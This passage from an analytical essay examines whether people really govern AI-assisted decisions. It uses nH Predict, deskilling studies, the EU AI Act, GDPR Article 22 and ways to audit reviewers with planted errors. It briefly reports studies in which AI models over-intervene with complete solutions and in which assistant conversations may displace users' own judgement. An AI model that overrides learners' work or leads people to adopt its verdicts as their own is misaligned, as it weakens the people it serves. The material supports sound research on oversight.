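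Aghion and Tirole conclude that some overload is good for an organisation. A busy superior cannot interfere much, so her subordinates put more work into proposals that are likely to survive. This benefit disappears when the adviser is software. If a hospital gives its nurse 70 proposed removals a week, she approves them carelessly and the software's proposals do not improve.

Their model also predicts more rubber-stamping when a decision is urgent, because each day spent investigating reduces the project's value. nH Predict helped create that urgency. According to STAT, naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the date the tool projected. The hospital can avoid this problem by keeping each patient on the call list until the nurse approves the removal, so that a late answer leads only to one more telephone call. If patients were removed unless she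 objected, the agent's recommendation would take effect whenever she was too busy to review it.

### Freedom to disagree

A reviewer with enough information and time may still give way if disagreeing has consequences for her. Former naviHealth employees told STAT that managers questioned staff who repeatedly tried to extend patients' stays, and asked whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late, which she blamed on her caseload. The company denies judging anyone on the target alone. But even one measure among several can change behaviour if it always favours the same decision.

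Insurers have a fair reason to monitor how long patients stay. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping some patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather be at home. But naviHealth's target measured how closely stays matched a projection, so an extra day counted against the coordinator whether or not the patient needed it.

A better measure would be whether the coordinator was right. Each month, a second clinician who has not seen the projections could review a random sample of stays, including some she extended and some she did not. The coordinator would then be accountable for both unnecessary days and premature discharges. For the same reason, the hospital manager should not praise nurses for a low override rate. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would be no better, because nurses would have to reject good proposals to reach it.

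### Loss of skill

Time and independence are of little use to a reviewer who can no longer do the task. The best-known evidence that AI can erode expert skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths at the end of 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 procedures. After the change they used AI for only some examinations, so the researchers could compare their unaided work in the three months before the change with their unaided work in the three months after it.

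Without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, and examined different patients in the two periods. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors could account for some of the fall. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate in the first. Since AI normally helps endoscopists find more growths, this suggests that something besides skill may have changed. The result is still a good reason to monitor skill, though it is weak evidence of how fast skill declines.

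New staff, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had four AI models watch a simulated student work through 1,500 problems in mathematics, programming and brain teasers. The models could step in once per problem, at any point. They did so 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. On 30 of the brain teasers, 50 people acting as teachers stepped in later and less often than the models, and they tended to give hints where the models gave complete solutions.

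The models' help changed more of the student's answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but it did not reliably improve the student's performance on related problems. The student was a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about people, but it suggests that a trainee nurse should try to assess a patient before seeing the agent's assessment.

The hospital already has its nurses choose 20 patients by hand each month. This gives them practice, but it is a poor test of whether their skill is declining. Budzyń and colleagues needed 1,443 patients to detect a fall of 6 points, so 20 a month would reveal only a very large loss.

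### Handing over judgement in ordinary use

People also give up judgement when nobody is rushing them or threatening their jobs. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could lead a user to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act against her values.

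Severe potential for distortion was rare. The classifier found it in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked Claude to judge who was right in a quarrel, or to write a message to a partner, which they apparently sent unchanged. A few later regretted it and said the words had not been theirs.

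In many of these conversations, users had asked for the verdict or script themselves. Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than average, so a company that looked only at user satisfaction would miss the problem.

The study used transcripts to measure the potential for harm, and could rarely establish what users did afterwards. It also studied consumers rather than professionals, who have colleagues, records and duties to other people. But it shows that good working conditions may not be enough. A manager with a free afternoon and a secure job can still ask the agent "What should I do?" and adopt the answer as her own.

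### The moral crumple zone

A person who had little control over a decision may still take the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was closed, and much of the blame fell on them.

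Amber Lynch described something similar, on a smaller scale, in her job at naviHealth. Some patients' relatives screamed at her when payments stopped, although a physician had the final say. She got used to explaining that she was only a messenger.

Defenders of named responsibility reply that naming a person also creates pressure to give her real power. She has a reason to demand information, time and the right to refuse, and outsiders can ask whether she had them. The UnitedHealth lawsuit offers some support for this. The contract claims survived because the insurer had promised in writing that clinical staff and physicians would decide, and that promise is also why it now has to disclose how it paid and assessed them. If its documents had not said who would decide, the plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case.

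But the pressure works slowly, and best for people with bargaining power. After three years, the lawsuit has not reached trial, while Lynch lost her job within months after the target was tightened to 1%. A junior reviewer who cannot turn down the role gets the blame but has no power to change her conditions.

Responsibility should therefore also reach the people who set those conditions. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal scholars that liability should take real authority into account, so that directors who oversee fewer activities bear more liability for each one. For medical AI, Pan and colleagues propose dividing accountability according to operational control. Physicians would answer for their judgement in each case, institutions for testing the system locally and fitting it into clinical work, and developers for its design and known limitations.

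In the hospital, the ward nurse can answer for a removal she had time to examine. If the manager gives her one hour a week for reviews that take nine hours, the manager should answer for the removals nobody examined.

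## Meeting the legal requirements for human involvement

If the manager gives the ward nurse one hour to do nine hours of reviews, the hospital may also have a legal problem. Several jurisdictions now have rules on how people must be involved in AI-assisted decisions, though the rules protect different things and some do not apply yet.

The EU AI Act imposes duties on an organisation even if a person makes every final decision. By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has special rules on automated decisions that do not apply if a person takes a sufficient part in the decision. The same is true of its British counterpart and California's privacy regulations. This gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer even if she improves nothing, which is the legal incentive Wilson and colleagues saw for "humanwashing".

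### The overseer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its main oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and health insurance pricing, and AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and an organisation that uses it the deployer.

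Article 14 is a rule about design. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
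- intervene while it runs, or bring it to a safe stop.

Understanding and interpreting the system helps the overseer check reliability, while the power to override or stop it helps her authorise and oversee the action. She can also choose not to use the system in a particular situation, which gives her some control over the method, but this power does not let her ask for a different analysis.

Awareness of automation bias is a low standard, since errors in AI advice lowered the scores of even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 14 also focuses on knowledge of the system and does not ensure that the overseer has independent information about the case. Because the provider identifies the oversight measures, including those it leaves to the deployer, it strongly influences what the overseer sees.

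According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months in most cases. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, which gives it some responsibility for the method.

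These duties cover several of the conditions for real authority, but Article 26 does not mention giving reviewers time or protecting those who disagree. "Support" could reasonably include both. If it does, the hospital would struggle to show that it supported the ward nurse.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As with two AI models, the second check adds little if both people misjudge the same blurred photographs. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more true matches, up to 10% if each person wrongly rejects 5%. The rule does not bind police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in their work.

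### What applies in December 2026

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Legal 500 reports that lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The lawmakers chose fixed dates, so organisations should not plan on another extension.

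The delay fits a wider shift towards softer regulation since 2024, which *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) had already described in the United States, the EU and China.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool from 2026 without meeting Articles 14 and 26, although suppliers change AI products so often that the exemption may not last. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline.

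A weaker duty already applies to AI systems in general. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), organisations must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

The invented hospital's agent could be high-risk if the software counts as a medical device, or if the ranking counts as a judgement about who is eligible for a public healthcare service. The manager should ask the supplier how it has classified the system and for what intended purpose, because the answer affects which duties the hospital has.

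### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by law or is based on the person's explicit consent.

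The EU's Court of Justice has limited how far an organisation can avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency, and she asked SCHUFA to show her her data and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

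The CJEU rejected that division of roles. It reasoned that "decision" is a broad term that can include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected people significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a person gets credit. Article 22 then prohibits it unless an exception applies.

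There was also a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation of the method from anyone. The credit agency would have no duty to give her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, and the bank usually could not give it because it lacked the information.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank has formal authority over the loan, but the Court's test depends on who has real authority. That test would be relevant to a dispute like the one over nH Predict if it arose under EU law.

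The judgment leaves national courts to establish whether a score played a determining role in a decision. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the German court still had to do this for this refusal. The CJEU set no percentage, and a percentage could mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. The score has changed very little if staff also examine income and debts and would have refused 95 of these applicants without seeing it, but it has determined all 97 refusals if staff look at nothing else.

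Article 22 may therefore cover the hospital even though a manager signs the call list. It might still not apply, for two reasons. Missing a telephone call may not be a significant enough effect, although it could be for a patient who then becomes seriously ill. The Court's worry that an applicant would have nobody to ask also applies less when the same hospital produces the ranking and acts on it. If Article 22 applies, the conditions are stricter because the hospital is using health data. It would need the patients' explicit consent or a legal basis in the substantial public interest, as well as safeguards for their rights.

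The EU may soon amend the GDPR. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that national governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The amendment does not change anyone's duties until it becomes law.

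### Human involvement in Britain, California and South Korea

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment on and contest those decisions, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

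Under British law, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. According to a commentary published by Chambers and Partners, a legal directory, the involvement must be active and genuine, and the human involved must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. An employee who reconsiders a rejection after a complaint may provide a safeguard, but was not involved in the original decision.

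Recruitment shows why the timing of human involvement matters. Suppose a tool reads 500 applications and passes 20 to a recruiter, who studies them carefully and hires one person. She is meaningfully involved in choosing among the 20, but no human was involved in rejecting the other 480. The law firm Edwin Coe calls such screening tools a textbook example of automated decision-making.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026, and Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

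California's regulations define human involvement in more detail. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the person does not meet all three requirements and the decision is significant, such as whether to hire or lend, the business must notify those affected beforehand and usually let them opt out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties.

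The requirement to analyse other relevant information is the most valuable part of this definition, because it gives the reviewer independent grounds for disagreeing. British authorities could reach the same result by holding that reviewing only the system's summary is not meaningful, but California's definition already excludes such a review.

South Korea follows the AI Act in placing duties on those who operate AI. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* says the country's AI Basic Act has imposed safety and transparency duties on operators of "high-impact" AI since January 2026. One of these duties is to provide for human management and supervision of the system. The Basic Act does not define human involvement as California does, so it does not by itself settle whether a supervisor must look beyond the output or be able to change a particular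 result.

### One reviewer or the whole process

Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* in the trade publication Risk.net. They say financial institutions should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as institutions would have done before AI was involved. The officials' views do not bind banks as a regulation would.

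Suppose a bank uses AI to draft 5,000 replies to complaints each week, and ten employees read 500 each. If 2% of the drafts misstate the same deadline, each employee corrects about ten and may treat them as isolated slips. Someone responsible for the whole process would see 100 identical errors and have their cause fixed. She could also question whether the bank should be using AI for these replies, which an employee cannot do by rejecting a draft.

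But reviewing individual outputs can work well when the reviewer is skilled and sees the evidence herself. The World Economic Forum article cites a study of more than 32,000 medical scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. They made roughly 640 overrides, of which about 570 corrected an error and 70 introduced one. The radiologists easily met the break-even condition for review, but they examined the scans themselves rather than a summary.

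Making someone responsible for a whole process can also be a formality, just as a signature can. A bank could name an executive who cannot change the supplier's model, set its limits or switch it off. For the officials' approach to work, she would need those powers and regular information about how individual cases turn out.

Lawmakers are taking different approaches. The World Economic Forum article describes proposed guidelines in Singapore that would make boards and senior managers responsible for AI-assisted decisions about lending, risk and fraud. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by a person with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. The AI Act combines both ideas. Under Article 26, banks can meet the duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the internal governance rules in financial law, but they must still assign competent people to oversee it.

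### How far the law reaches into the decision

| Rule | Framing | Method choice | Reliability check | Authorisation and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Only the power to set the tool aside in a particular situation | Yes | Yes, including a power to stop |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | No | Input data, if the deployer controls them | Yes, through monitoring and competent overseers | Yes; overseers need authority |
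| GDPR, Article 22 | No | Limits when an automated system may decide | Partly, when someone contests a decision | Yes, through human intervention |
| UK rules | No | Looser limits than the GDPR's | Yes, if the involvement is to be meaningful | Yes, before the decision takes effect |
| California regulations | No | Partly, through the opt-out | Yes, using other relevant information too | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | Not directly | Human supervision, without a detailed test | Human supervision, without a detailed test |

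All six rules are mainly about the output and the action. They are written as if somebody has already set the question, and none gives the decision-maker a right to reopen it.

Other legal rules do restrict framing and method. The AI Act prohibits some uses outright, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, so managers may not lawfully ask a system those questions. Under the GDPR, an organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes. On method, the German provision at issue in the SCHUFA case allowed a score to be used only if the data were demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method, and it forbade scores based on addresses alone. The German court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with Article 22.

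Restrictions like these rule out some bad questions and methods, but they do not put a person in charge of choosing among the rest. "Reducing avoidable readmissions" is a specific and legitimate purpose for a hospital, and it fits both the question of who is most likely to return and the manager's other question, whom a call would help most. The hospital could comply with every rule in the table and still ask who is most likely to return, even though calling those patients would prevent far fewer readmissions.

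The AI Act may even strengthen the supplier's control over the question. A deployer has to follow the instructions for use, and an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's much heavier duties. These rules make sense for safety, since nobody has tested the system for the new purpose. But they make it harder to change the question after buying the tool, so the manager should decide on her question before the hospital signs a contract.

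### The person on the list

Even a manager who controls all four points could treat patients unfairly. Her authority concerns who decides within the hospital, but patients may have had no say in whether or how it assesses them. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses a system, and also asks whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the judgement.

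The person affected by a decision has some legal rights. If Article 22 of the GDPR permits a solely automated decision because of a contract or her consent, she can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies when a decision based on most Annex III systems has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

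This right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the new timetable does not delay it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it need not give explanations until then.

People also need to know that an AI system assessed them. Article 26 will require deployers to tell them, but it is among the postponed rules. Public registers are not yet a substitute for telling people directly. Mark and Morison cite a Dutch finding that only 5% of the AI systems government bodies reported were in the public register.

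Most of these rights apply only after someone else has chosen what to measure. Ji makes this point about recourse, the ability to get an unfavourable decision reversed. An applicant may learn that she would get the loan if she earned more, but the lender has already decided to judge her by a predicted repayment rate. The AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to get their agreement. California's opt-out comes closer to giving people a say in the method, since they can sometimes refuse automated assessment, but they cannot choose the standard a human then applies.

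In the hospital, a patient who got no call might discover that the agent had relied on a wrong record of an appointment the clinic had cancelled. She could ask the hospital to correct it. If the record was right and the agent predicted that a call would do little for her, there is no error to correct, and her objection is to giving calls to the patients who benefit most when others are more ill or more frightened. Only the manager can act on that objection. The best time for the manager to hear it is before she signs the framing log, when she could ask a few former patients and their carers to read it.

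## Testing whether a person really governed the decision

Suppose the patients give their views, the manager signs the framing log and the calls begin. A year later, an auditor checks whether she governed the decision. He finds her signature on the log, the trial report and the order to start the calls, and the ward nurse's initials beside every removal from the list.

The signatures show who accepted responsibility, but not how closely anyone examined the decision. As the ICO points out, a hiring manager may weigh one candidate's score, profile and answers, then reject another with a click because an automated process gave that candidate a low score.

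Good results are weak evidence that a person governed the decision. Li and Su (2026), in *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, point out that a decision can be right by chance even if someone copied the AI's output uncritically. A fall in readmissions may show that the calls helped, but it can't show who chose them. The auditor therefore has to examine the decision process separately from the outcome.

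### What an override rate can hide

Suppose the agent made 2,000 recommendations to remove a patient that year, and the ward nurse overrode 60 of them, or 3%. With e for the agent's error rate, c for the share of errors she catches and f for the share of sound recommendations she wrongly rejects,

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Very different reviewers can produce the same 3%:

| Reviewer | Faulty recommendations | Faulty ones she overrides | Sound ones she overrides | Faulty ones that get through |
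|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with a good system | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a poor system | 400 | 60 | 0 | 340 |
| Overriding at random | 60 | 2 | 58 | 58 |

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit found that officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the audit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It accepts that the figure may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises questions about how independently the officers judged the risk.

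The trade-press article *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (People Managing People) suggests counting documented overrides in three workflows over six months. This first step takes little effort, and a count of zero is a good reason to investigate. But an enterprise architect quoted in the article says systems usually record the final outcome and often omit the disagreement, so a low count may also mean nobody logged the overrides.

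### Who set the question and chose the method

To check who framed the question, the auditor looks for a version that a person wrote before the agent produced its own. The manager's page is good evidence if she e-mailed it to a colleague before the first prompt, because she could not have altered that copy later. He also checks what the page contains, because if it says only "reduce readmissions", the agent may still have supplied the constraints, the options and the test of success.

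Next he compares the page with the question the hospital finally used. If the wording changed, he needs to know who proposed the change and why the manager accepted it. A why-not log helps, although she could have filled it in afterwards.

To check who governed the method, he asks which alternatives people considered, who proposed each one and who rejected it. A plan dated before the results arrived that compares a trial with an analysis of old records is much better evidence than a paragraph in the final report. An m-value can show that a result is unusual among the possible analyses, but not who chose the analysis. He can also ask the manager why the hospital ran a trial. She doesn't need to know the statistics, but she should be able to say that the nurses may have phoned the sickest patients the year before.

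### Whether the reviewer would have caught an error

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many she catches. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need testing like those of any other control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the people who authorise major decisions at AI companies by measuring the share of deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents that they override.

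Suppose the auditor's team had planted 40 faulty recommendations among the hospital's 2,000, each proposing to remove a patient who plainly needed a call, and the nurse caught 14, or 35%. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 50%, so she probably misses at least half of errors like these.

The 3% override rate would not have revealed this. Of her 60 overrides, 14 were of planted errors and 46 were of genuine recommendations. Her override rate would have been 4.3% if she had caught all 40 planted errors and 2.3% if she had caught none, a difference of only two percentage points.

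We can also use the catch rate to estimate roughly how many real errors she missed. Suppose a second clinician examines the 46 genuine overrides and finds that 28 were justified and 18 were mistakes. If the nurse catches 35% of real errors too, there were about 28 ÷ 0.35 = 80 real errors, and she missed about 52. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of 28 to 99 missed errors.

This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones, so the choice of errors matters. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors that put a rating two points off and 55% of those that put it four points off. Overall, they caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings.

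Omissions may be especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI reviewers check them. Together, the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People may miss different kinds of errors, but some of the hospital's planted errors should be omissions, such as a recommendation that leaves out a cancelled appointment. The team could model the rest on mistakes the agent has made.

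The test should also record what the reviewer does after noticing an error. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a problem without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error, compared with 17% where it was correct.

Asking the nurse how sure she was would be a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

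Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the gap may be the time it took to fix the code. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, so software that measures attention by activity could misjudge a careful reader. If the hospital's log shows that the nurse approved a removal after four seconds, the auditor can be fairly sure she didn't open the patient's notes, but if she took eight minutes, she may have been reading them or doing something else.

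### Planting errors in live work

Airports have done this for years. Their X-ray systems project images of guns, knives and bombs onto pictures of real bags and record whether the screener responds. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the projected items also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. The odds of passing a covert test rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the projected images.

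The airport data also show how many planted errors a fair comparison of individuals needs. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 images on average. Forty planted errors can therefore reveal a serious weakness in the hospital's review process, but they can't justify disciplining this nurse or ranking her against another.

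Screeners scored higher on projected images than in covert tests, partly because some of the images looked artificial. Pistillo and colleagues likewise expect planted-error tests to overstate how often people catch real errors, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. They found no published test of this kind on the people who review AI agents inside AI companies, though researchers had tested the AI monitors this way.

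A planted error can hurt someone if it is acted on. At the airport, the system tells the screener at once that an image was fictional, and she then inspects the bag again without it. The hospital would similarly need software that cancels every planted removal before it reaches the call list, whatever the nurse decides. The team should use copies of old cases and keep invented facts out of patients' real records. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) accepts planted anomalies only if they don't affect individuals or harm the reviewers' performance. For urgent decisions, that probably means using a simulation.

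Testing also uses some of the attention it is meant to measure. At 8 minutes each, 40 planted cases take 5 hours 20 minutes of the nurse's time. A nurse who expects planted cases may also start rejecting sound recommendations, so the team has to count those rejections too. The hospital should tell its nurses that it runs such tests, without saying which cases are planted.

An organisation that can't plant errors can track real ones instead. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether and how people reviewed each AI output, what defects were found later, how severe they were and how long they took to find. This involves no deception, but it misses errors that nobody discovers.

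### Counting both kinds of mistake

A reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error, so a fair measure must count both wrongly following the AI and wrongly rejecting it. Researchers call this measuring "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no standard way to measure it. Many researchers report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but neither figure shows whether the person or the AI was right.

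A better approach, which ten of the 22 experiments used, needs the reviewer's own answer before she sees the AI's. Suppose a nurse marks 400 discharge notes "appointment" or "no appointment", then sees the agent's marks and may change hers. They disagree on 60 notes, and a clerk rings the clinics to find out who was right:

| Nurse's final choice | Agent right, nurse wrong at first | Nurse right at first, agent wrong |
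|---|---|---|
| Switches to the agent's mark | 30, correctly | 12, wrongly following |
| Keeps her own mark | 10, wrongly rejecting | 8, correctly |

The measure consists of two percentages, using formulas from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

relative AI reliance = correct switches ÷ (correct switches + wrong rejections) = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

relative self-reliance = own correct answers kept ÷ (own correct answers kept + wrong switches) = 8 ÷ 20 = 40%

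The nurse is fairly good at accepting correction but poor at standing her ground. Merging the columns would hide this. She was right on 38 of the 60 notes, or 63%, whereas a nurse who always copied the agent would have been right on 40, or 67%. If the auditor wants a single figure, he can average the percentages from the two columns. This nurse scores 57.5%, while a nurse who always or never follows the agent scores 50%.

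The second percentage comes from only 20 notes, so its 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%. The measure also leaves out notes on which the nurse and the agent made the same mistake, and it works only when the right answer is known. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review tested novices, so there is little evidence of what a good score would be for an experienced nurse.

### Whether anyone could have stopped the action

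Last, the auditor tests whether the manager could have refused. He compares the time of each approval with the time the agent acted. If the manager approved Monday's list at 9.00 but the first call went out at 8.55, rejecting the list would not have stopped that call. He also checks that the software let her reject the list and that somebody had told her she could.

He then asks whether anyone has ever used the power and what happened to that person. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the right to override it. But the EDPS describes heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who read only the job description would have missed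 these constraints and concluded that the advisers were in charge.

If nobody has stopped the hospital's agent in a year, there may have been no need. The auditor can use a drill to test whether staff could stop it. The nurse on duty withdraws the agent's access on an ordinary morning, and the auditor watches whether the agent halts and whether the nurses can work from the last approved list. The drill can't show whether a junior nurse would dare to do this when the manager was under pressure, so the auditor can also ask the nurses privately.

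### A one-page record

The auditor's work would be easier if people had recorded their part in each stage at the time. Mathematicians have a similar problem when AI contributes to a proof. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose five scales for describing such work:

| Scale | Question | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| F | Who formulated the problem? | F-0: people; F-1: people gave a broad aim and AI reshaped it; F-2: AI found the question |
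| S | How did AI take part in the solution? | S-0: direct prompting; S-1: sustained exchange; S-2: automated search or agents |
| A | Who checked the reasoning? | A-0: nobody checked all of it; A-1: the authors or collaborators; A-2: an independent expert; A-3: a proof-checking program |
| N | How sound are the computations? | N-0: the proof needs none; N-1: ordinary numerical evidence; N-2: a rigorous certificate; N-3: a certificate that someone reproduced independently or verified formally |
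| T | Who wrote the explanation? | T-0: mainly AI; T-1: authors revised an AI draft; T-2: mainly people |

Tian and Narayanan applied the scales to 24 recent results in information theory, the mathematics of communication. People had formulated the problem in every case (F-0), though the sample was only illustrative. Verification varied much more. For one result, AI agents produced computations with rigorous certificates (N-2), but its author said he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan inferred A-0 for the reasoning. They hold that a result is only as secure as the weakest step it depends on.

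Two of their rules would suit any organisation. The first is that accepting responsibility for a paper doesn't count as evidence of having checked it. The second is to enter a dash where the public account doesn't support a classification, as they did for the checking of the reasoning in nine of the 24 cases.

The hospital needs two more lines, because the scales don't cover who chose the method or who authorised an action. Its record might look like this:

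| Stage | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | F-0: the manager wrote it | Page e-mailed to the ward nurse before the first prompt |
| Method (added) | The manager and a statistician chose a trial over last year's records | Dated plan with the rejected options |
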